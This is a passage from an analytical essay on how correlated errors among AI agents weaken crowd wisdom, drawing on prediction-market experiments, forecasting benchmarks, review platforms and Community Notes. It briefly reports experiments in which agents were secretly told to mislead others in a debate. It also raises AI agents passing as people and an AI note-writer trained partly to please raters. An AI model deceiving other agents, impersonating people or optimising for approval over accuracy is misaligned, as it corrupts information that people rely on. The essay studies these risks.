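When a crowd of agents produces a poor price, the agents may have had nothing different to contribute, or they may have had separate facts and failed to combine them. Galanis isolated the second possibility by giving each of three agents its own private information and letting them trade. The four versions of the market differed in how much the agents had to work out from one another's trades:

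- **Easy:** the answer is yes if at least two of three facts are true, as in the example of the three countries.
- **Medium:** all three facts must be true, and the last trader knows that one of them is false.
- **Hard:** all three facts must be true, and they are.
- **Very hard:** the answer is yes if exactly two facts are true. All three are, and each trader knows every fact except one.

In every version, traders who reasoned perfectly would reach the right price, but that can be demanding. In the very hard version, the first trader knows facts B and C, the second knows A and C, and the third knows A and B. Each knows that two facts are true but can't tell whether the third is, so the first two traders leave the price at 50p.

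The third trader can work out the answer because the second trader left the price unchanged. The first trader's price of 50p shows that B and C are not both false, since exactly two facts could not then be true. So if C were false, B would have to be true, and the second trader, who knows A, would have known the answer and moved the price to 0 or £1. The second trader didn't, so C is true. All three facts are therefore true, and the answer is no.

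Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets in January 2026 with eight models, and another 576 in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the January markets, the median final price implied a probability for the right answer of nearly 100% in the easy and medium versions, 73% in the hard one and 50% in the very hard one. In the table, a market is right if its price ended within 10p of the truth, and badly wrong if within 10p of the opposite.

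| Version | January: right | January: badly wrong | April: right | April: badly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 69% | 6% | 81% | 0% |
| Medium | 69% | 15% | 100% | 0% |
| Hard | 44% | 26% | 51% | 19% |
| Very hard | 19% | 30% | 17% | 10% |

The stronger models didn't solve the very hard version more often, but they were less confident when wrong. Two-thirds of their markets ended near 50p, up from 38% in January. A price near 50p limits a trader's losses but gives an onlooker no information about the answer. People struggle at about the same point. In comparable experiments, most manage no more than two steps of reasoning about what others know. The puzzle is a version of a famous one about guessing the colour of your own hat. The January models could describe the hat puzzle when asked, but none seems to have recognised it in the market.

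Letting agents post public comments didn't improve prices. The agents could have settled the question by stating what they knew, but they often kept it to themselves. Trading for nine rounds instead of three didn't help either.

These markets also show that copies of one model can pool information when they each have different information. Of the 144 easy markets in April, 108 had three traders running on the same model. At least 80 of those 108 ended at the right price, a minimum that assumes the mixed team succeeded every time.

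Galanis also compared single-model teams with mixed ones. In January, eight teams consisted of three copies of one model and four combined different models. How much a team's members differed in general ability had no detectable effect on errors in the average or typical market. Larger differences were associated with slightly smaller errors only in the worst fifth of markets. This is weak evidence about the value of mixing models, because the comparison measured diversity by differences in ability. Three equally capable models from different companies would count as having no diversity. Each trader's private facts were also accurate and separate, so the agents had few shared misconceptions that a different model could correct.

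### Where AI forecasters stand now

The best AI forecasters are now much better than the models in Schoenegger's study. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In an earlier round, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better), according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on questions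 taken from prediction markets.

The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this measures new systems against an old snapshot of human forecasting. Good Judgment has a stake in the comparison because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair, and the institute acknowledges it in its own caveats.

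The forecasting site Metaculus avoids that problem by having professionals and bots answer the same new questions. In mid-2025, a team of the best bots trailed ten professionals by 20 points per question. By spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points, with an uncertainty range from 4.9 points behind to 2.4 ahead. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap was 0.26 points in the summer, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judges that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised systems.

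In the summer tournament, a team of the ten best bots nearly tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points. Many of the extra bots were presumably weaker, but unrelated mistakes would mostly have cancelled out, so the drop suggests that the bots shared some of their mistakes. Adding many vague forecasts may also have pulled a confident one towards 50%.

### Forecasts that repeat the price

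A forecast can be accurate and still add nothing to what everyone knows. On ForecastBench's market questions, most systems see a recent market price before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, August 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, calculates that a forecaster who simply repeated that price would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

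ForecastBench runs its own baseline models with and without the market price. Without it, they scored 51.5, barely better than an uninformed guess. With it, they scored 68.1, which is still lower than the score for simply copying the price, although it looks like real skill. Of the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did clearly better once he allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system, at 76.6, and the superforecasters, at 75.6, came closest to beating it.

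A forecast that only follows the market price has a likelihood ratio of 1 for a reader who has already seen the price, so it adds no evidence. Dozens of the forecasters had correlations above 0.95 with the market price. Dominus cautions that this resemblance doesn't prove copying, since outside entrants don't publish what their systems were shown. Good forecasters working separately would also end up close to a good price. But a reader who treats ten AI systems' agreement with Polymarket as ten confirmations is probably counting the Polymarket price again each time.

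### AI traders on real markets

AI agents already trade with real money. Robinhood, one of the largest American retail trading platforms, announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own agents to their accounts. There seems to be no reliable public figure for how much of the trading on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket comes from AI agents. A figure for all automated trading wouldn't show this, because it would include simple programs that quote prices without forecasting the outcome.

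AI systems have had mixed results trading on prediction markets so far. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe a project called Prediction Arena, in which six leading models traded real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, while the average loss on Polymarket was about 1%. Losses are a poor measure of forecasting, because a trader with accurate probabilities can still bet too much or at the wrong time. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports start-up founders' claims that their systems make money on these markets, but founders have an obvious commercial incentive to make such claims.

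Unlike star ratings, prediction markets have some protection against errors shared by many similar agents. A trader who keeps losing has less money to bet, while a reviewer who misjudges one product counts just as much on the next. Copying the price earns nothing, so traders have a reason to look for what everyone else has missed. The price also doesn't depend on how many traders hold each view. Galanis cites a study of real prediction markets in which informed traders were a small minority, but markets that included them forecast better. If 900 agents running on the same model overprice a contract, a few people who know better and have enough money can correct the price.

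That protection fails if nobody knows better, or if those who do can't afford to bet against everyone else. It also depends on traders gathering information, and Galanis cites evidence from stock markets that algorithmic trading can reduce the effort they put into this, which makes prices less informative about companies' real value.

### When accuracy outweighs lost diversity

Suppose every forecaster in a crowd starts consulting the same excellent model. Each forecast gets better, but they also become more alike, so the crowd's average may improve or deteriorate. The earlier formula for correlated errors shows which. If each forecast has an error variance of σ² and the error correlation is ρ, the average of a large crowd has an error variance of about ρσ². Writing "before" and "after" for the values without and with the model, the crowd gains only if

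$$\rho_{\text{after}}\,\sigma^2_{\text{after}} < \rho_{\text{before}}\,\sigma^2_{\text{before}}$$

So if the model makes errors eight times as correlated, it has to cut the error variance to less than an eighth.

Suppose forecasters are typically 20 percentage points away from the best forecast possible with the available information, and their errors have a correlation of 0.1. After they all consult the model, they are typically only 12 points off, but their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

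| Number of forecasters | Typical error of the average, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 points | 12.0 points |
| 3 | 12.6 points | 11.2 points |
| 5 | 10.6 points | 11.0 points |
| 100 | 6.6 points | 10.7 points |

The model makes each forecaster more accurate, which helps anyone who relies on one or three of them, but it makes the average of a hundred forecasters less accurate. For that average to be as accurate as it was without the model, the model would have to reduce each person's typical error to about 7 points.

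The answer depends a lot on how alike the forecasters already were. If their errors already had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they all read the same newspapers, the average of a hundred forecasts would be 14 points off without the model and 10.7 points off with it. Losing diversity does the most harm in crowds that had plenty of it. Begin and colleagues' ten simulated traders on one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, so they had almost no diversity to lose.

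The calculation assumes a plain average. In a market, the informed minority could keep the price accurate even if most traders followed the model. But that minority would need information the model lacked or the ability to recognise its mistakes.

There is little direct evidence on people who all consult one model, but ForecastBench offers a rough parallel. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters all saw the same market prices before answering, and some of their written explanations relied on those prices. Their median forecast still beat the market on the 57 market questions that have since resolved, with a Brier score of 0.083 against 0.100, so the shared starting point evidently didn't stop them from contributing their own judgment. But superforecasters are an elite group, and they had to find their own reasons to accept or reject a price. A model supplies reasons along with its number, and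 forecasters who adopt those reasons may have less to add.

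## What restores the value of aggregate opinion

The superforecasters who beat the market price could do so because each still brought some judgement of their own. Some remedies for correlated opinion involve finding more of this individual judgement or giving it more weight. Others involve trying to establish who is speaking, or checking the claim directly.

### Mixing model families

Using several model families for a job reduces the effect of errors that come from one model's training, but not of errors that most models share.

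In the tests by Begin and colleagues, errors had a correlation of 0.68 between runs of one model and 0.40 between different models. Suppose a crowd contains F equally large families, each represented by one model. Two agents picked at random belong to the same family 1/F of the time, so the average correlation in a very large crowd is

$$\bar\rho = 0.40 + \frac{0.28}{F}$$

and the formula for the effective number of opinions makes the crowd worth 1 divided by that.

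| Families | Average correlation | Worth in independent opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| Unlimited | 0.40 | 2.5 |

Begin and colleagues are more optimistic, estimating that a mix of ten Llama and Qwen agents amounts to about 2.3 effective forecasters. That seems too high, because if five agents run on each model, four of any agent's nine partners still share its model. With correlations of about 0.60 within each model and 0.40 between them, the formula gives 1.9.

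The drawback of mixing model families is that the second family may be less accurate. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu prove that if models err independently, the best team of a given size consists of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a weaker model can be the better addition. In their example, four models from different families correctly answered a question about transport along nerve fibres, while a team made up mostly of GPT models got it wrong despite its higher average accuracy (81% versus 72%). The question was chosen to illustrate the point, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

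They also calculate how many errors remain however many models vote. In their model, each AI system has a hidden score on each question, part of it common to all systems and part of it its own, and it errs when the score is too low. If every system is right with probability α and the scores have a correlation of ρ, the error rate of an unlimited crowd is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

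where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For systems that are right 80% of the time, with a score correlation of 0.4, the crowd is still wrong on 9% of questions. (The correlation between the errors themselves would be lower than 0.4.) To get below such a floor, a developer would have to train models on separate data or for different objectives, which Denisov-Blanch and colleagues list among the few things that could change their pessimistic conclusion about voting.

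### Weighting by information

Suppose 990 agents run on one model and ten people also give estimates. Everyone is equally accurate, and the people's errors are unrelated to each other's and to the agents'. If one person's error has a variance of 1, the agents' average has a variance of 0.68 and the people's average has a variance of 0.1. Counting all thousand by head gives an average with variance

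$$0.99^2 \times 0.68 + 0.01^2 \times 0.1 \approx 0.67$$

which makes the whole crowd worth 1.5 opinions. The ten people might as well have stayed at home.

The best average weights each group by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The precision is about 1.5 for the agents and 10 for the people. Because the two groups err independently, their precisions add up to about 11.5. Each person gets about 670 times the weight of each agent, but the agents together still get 13% of the total.

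Besides equal accuracy, this result assumes that the errors average to zero, that the correlation is known, and that someone can tell the agents from the people. The table changes one assumption at a time and shows how many single-person opinions the crowd is equivalent to.

| Change | Counted by head | Properly weighted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| The agents' typical error is half a person's | 6.0 | 15.9 |
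| The people's errors have a correlation of 0.2 | 1.5 | 5.0 |

More accurate agents deserve more weight, 37% in this case, but the people still supply most of the information. The last row is probably more realistic, because people read the same newspapers.

Finding the right weights normally takes a record of settled questions, like the one behind Douven's learned weighting of forecasts. Ai, Pan and colleagues try to do without one in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025). They first show that if voters err independently and each is right with probability x on questions with K options, the best weight for a vote is

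$$w = \ln\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}$$

With two options, this weight is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so adding weights is the same as multiplying ratios. In the earlier example of an expert voting with two weaker colleagues, the expert gets a weight of 2.2 and the colleagues 0.4 each. The expert now outvotes the two combined, which raises the group's accuracy from 79% to 90%.

One method estimates each model's accuracy from how often its answers match the other models'. With four fairly strong models from different families, it beat a majority vote by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points on three datasets. On multiple-choice questions where at least two of the four had picked the same wrong answer, accuracy rose from 17% to only 25%.

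The method also treats agreement with the others as a sign of accuracy, a weakness that four models from four families would hardly expose. In a crowd of ten people and 990 agents running on one model, each agent would agree with nearly everyone and appear highly accurate, while the people would appear to be poor guessers. Weights based on past accuracy on settled questions avoid this problem.

### Collecting answers before showing them

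A review site could hide a product's ratings from each buyer until that buyer has submitted one. This prevents cascades but doesn't reduce common error, which appeared as correlations of 0.68 and 0.40 between agents that never saw one another's answers.

Keeping agents separate also has a drawback, because discussion can correct mistakes. Begin and colleagues secretly told some agents in a group of ten to mislead the rest, then had the group debate questions. With one misleading agent, the debate reached the right answer 74% of the time, against 70% for an agent working alone, a difference barely larger than the margin of error. With nine misleading agents, the debate was right only 44% of the time. A platform can keep most of the benefits of both separation and discussion by recording each agent's first answer, then opening the discussion and publishing the totals from before and after.

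### The surprisingly popular rule

Sometimes the majority is wrong and only a minority knows the right answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find that minority's answer without knowing who is in the minority. Each person answers the question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. The method then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

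Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people think it is, but the capital is Harrisburg. In an illustration by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, 80% of people say yes and expect 95% to agree with them. The other 20% know the capital is Harrisburg, so they say no, but they expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction is therefore 92% yes and 8% no. Because "no" actually gets 20% of the vote, more than predicted, it is surprisingly popular and wins.

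The rule is based on comparing two possible cases. If Philadelphia were the capital, perhaps 90% of people would say yes, and since it isn't, perhaps 60% do. Respondents who know both figures but don't know whether Philadelphia is the capital will predict a share in between. The actual share of yes votes is then lower than predicted, even though yes still has a majority.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions, where it made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote overall, 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. The rule removes the dependence that comes from shared knowledge, as their test on art prices shows most clearly. Everyone knows that few artworks sell for more than $30,000, so every voter leans towards a low price, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for each voter. For a $100,000 work, the average art professional had a 30%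 chance of choosing a high price, but the majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

The rule requires asking each person one extra question, and someone who wants an answer to win can submit a dishonestly low prediction for it. It also can't go beyond the evidence the respondents have, so somebody has to know the truth and expect to be outvoted.

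Agents on one model may have no better-informed minority, because they all have the same knowledge and disagree mostly by chance. In a mixed crowd, a better-informed model could be that minority. But in tests by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, the rule never consistently beat a single answer. Models were much better at predicting how other models would vote than at identifying the right answer. The researchers suggest using those predictions instead to flag questions on which models are likely to share a mistake and should look something up.

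Ai and colleagues also find that the rule does worse than a majority vote for models when it uses predictions inferred from the models' other answers. In a simulation of two-option questions with four voters who were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the majority was right 85% of the time and the rule 80%. But their proof and this simulation assume that voters err independently, which excludes the shared mistakes the rule was designed to overcome, so the tests on real models are better evidence against the rule.

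### Naming the model

Begin and colleagues suggest that platforms consider disclosing which model each agent runs on. This would provide the information needed to weight agents' opinions, though it wouldn't make their errors more independent. The label would have to name the underlying model, since Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave almost identical wrong answers under different brand names.

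The social network X discloses some information about AI authorship in Community Notes, its programme in which volunteers write and rate corrections to misleading posts. X has let AI accounts write notes since 2025 and labels those notes as AI-generated. But by March 2026 it hadn't said who operated the accounts or which models they used, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. X's own team has since published the code of its largest AI writer. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain that AI writers are hard to tell apart because one operator may run several accounts and one account may combine several methods.

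Disclosure also depends on honest labels, and a few false ones remove much of its benefit. If ten of the 990 agents in the earlier example pass as people, the weighted average is worth about 4.5 independent opinions instead of 11.5.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Proof of personhood is meant to stop agents from passing as people. A trusted body checks that someone is a distinct human, and the platform allows that person one account. This removes the dependence that arises when one operator speaks through 88 accounts.

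Proof of personhood can't show that people formed their opinions independently. A thousand verified buyers would all pass the check even if they had all asked the same assistant to review a kettle. Such proof is therefore most useful in a poll, where each person's view counts wherever it came from, and least useful for settling a factual question, such as whether the kettle will last.

Schroeder and colleagues favour stronger proof of identity as a defence against AI swarms, but they point out serious problems with it. Millions of people online have no identification, biometric checks such as face or iris scans put privacy at risk, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. A rule requiring real names would also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. To address these problems, they suggest letting people post anonymously after verification, repeating the check from time to time, and charging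 a symbolic fee. With suitable cryptography, a platform could confirm that an account belongs to a verified person without learning which one. But a person could still rent a verified account to an AI agent.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes deals with dependence in a different way. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Raters score a note 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful or 0 for not helpful, and the system explains each score as a sum:

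$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the average level of all ratings and iᵤ is how generous rater u is. The product fᵤfₙ measures how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. The approval that these terms don't explain is iₙ, the note's helpfulness. The system estimates all of these from the ratings alone, though in practice the viewpoint scale runs roughly from the political left to the political right. A note appears only if its iₙ is at least 0.40, its fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it meets some further conditions.

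Suppose ordinary raters have a baseline rating of 0.4, and half have a viewpoint of +1 and half have −1. Both sides give note A an average of 0.9, so its helpfulness is 0.5 and it can appear. Note B averages 1.0 from one side and 0.2 from the other, so its helpfulness is 0.2 and its viewpoint is 0.4, and it stays hidden. If the side that likes note B supplies 90% of its ratings, its average rises to 0.92, higher than note A's, but its helpfulness remains about 0.2. Extra raters from one side add very little, as do extra agents running the same model when their opinions are properly weighted.

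The system is also designed to be cautious about notes with few ratings. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), it treats each note as if it began with about nine ratings that showed no helpfulness. Note A would therefore need 36 ratings before it could appear.

This caution has drawbacks. Only about 9% of proposed notes ever appear, and up to early 2025 they appeared an average of 26 hours after the post, when most people had already seen it. Laprevotte reports that Meta, which shows about 6% of notes in its version, found the system too slow and too open to manipulation to expand to more countries. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) supports the concern about manipulation with simulations in which hostile raters making up 5% to 20% of the total could keep chosen helpful notes hidden.

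AI-written notes do well under this system. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes higher on average. X still showed a smaller share of them (13% against 18%), at least partly because the AI had to wait until users flagged a post and so collected fewer ratings. Among raters who had scored every note on a post, the AI notes did slightly better. The most distinctive fault of the AI notes was being unnecessary, often because the AI had taken a joke literally.

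Across the whole programme, the R Street Institute found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. Human contributors also write many notes about posts that few people see or rate, which may be why this comparison favours AI much more.

A few AI contributors now write more than half of these notes. The news site Indicator found that eight of them wrote just over half of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, a single AI writer built on X's Grok models wrote 52%, according to Miller and colleagues. On 42% of the posts that had a helpful note, only AI writers had proposed one. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that human contributors saw no need for an alternative, but some may not have noticed the post.

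Only people rate the notes, as planned in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025). That protects readers from many of the AI writer's mistakes, but raters can't approve a correction that nobody wrote. If Grok consistently misses a particular false claim, posts making that claim may go uncorrected unless another writer adds a note. X also trained part of the AI writer on raters' past judgments of helpfulness, so its high approval partly reflects skill at pleasing raters. The best evidence that approved notes are accurate is a study cited by Miller and colleagues, which found 97% of a sample of notes about Covid vaccines entirely accurate. That study appeared before AI accounts could write notes.

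The mechanism removes errors that follow a political divide but not errors that both sides share. If raters on the left and the right ask the same assistant whether a note is true, their agreement will look like agreement between opponents even though both are relying on one model's verdict.

### Checking the claim itself

The most reliable remedy is evidence whose errors are unrelated to the agents' errors. In the earlier example with blind spots on 5% of questions, a large crowd's majority verdict had a likelihood ratio of 19. A laboratory test of the kettle that is right 95% of the time also has a ratio of 19. If its errors are unrelated to the agents', the two ratios multiply to 361. Someone who gave the claim a 1% chance should then raise that to 78%, compared with 16% from the agents' verdict alone.

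If answers can be checked, a crowd can also be useful when most of its members are wrong, because one correct answer is enough. Suppose a model writes a working program in one attempt out of ten, and its attempts are independent. A vote among 25 attempts would probably pick a faulty program if the failures were alike. But there is a 93% chance that at least one attempt works, and running all 25 will find it. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues say this is why repeated sampling has been so successful in mathematics and programming. Repeated sampling still fails when every attempt is wrong.

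Each kind of check has limits. Running a program reveals only the faults that the tests cover. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof, but people still have to check that the proved statement is the one they meant. Measurement costs money, and outcomes take time to observe, such as two years for a kettle that is supposed to last that long. None of these checks can settle whether people should like the kettle's colour.

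### A procedure for any consensus

A reader or a platform can go through these steps in order.

1. **Decide what the consensus is supposed to show.** If it is what buyers think, check that the contributors are distinct buyers, that the views are their own, and that they resemble the buyers who didn't respond. The remaining steps are for questions of fact.
2. **Group the contributions by what could have led them astray together.** This may be a model, an operator, a document or an earlier answer that they all saw. Put agents of unknown origin in one group.
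3. **Count each group as one or two opinions, however large it is.** The exception is a group whose members observed different things, such as buyers who each described their own kettle to the same assistant.
4. **Think of a mistake the largest group could be making.** If its members would agree just as readily were the claim false, set their agreement aside.
5. **Look for evidence that wouldn't share that mistake.** For a kettle, this could be a laboratory test or the rate at which buyers return it.
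6. **Check a random sample of past unanimous verdicts on similar questions.** The share that turned out wrong limits how confident anyone should be in the next one. Platforms can do this far more easily than readers can.

Someone buying a cheap kettle can reasonably stop after the third step. A hospital that relies on a panel of models to read scans should complete all six steps, and repeat the sixth whenever it changes a model.
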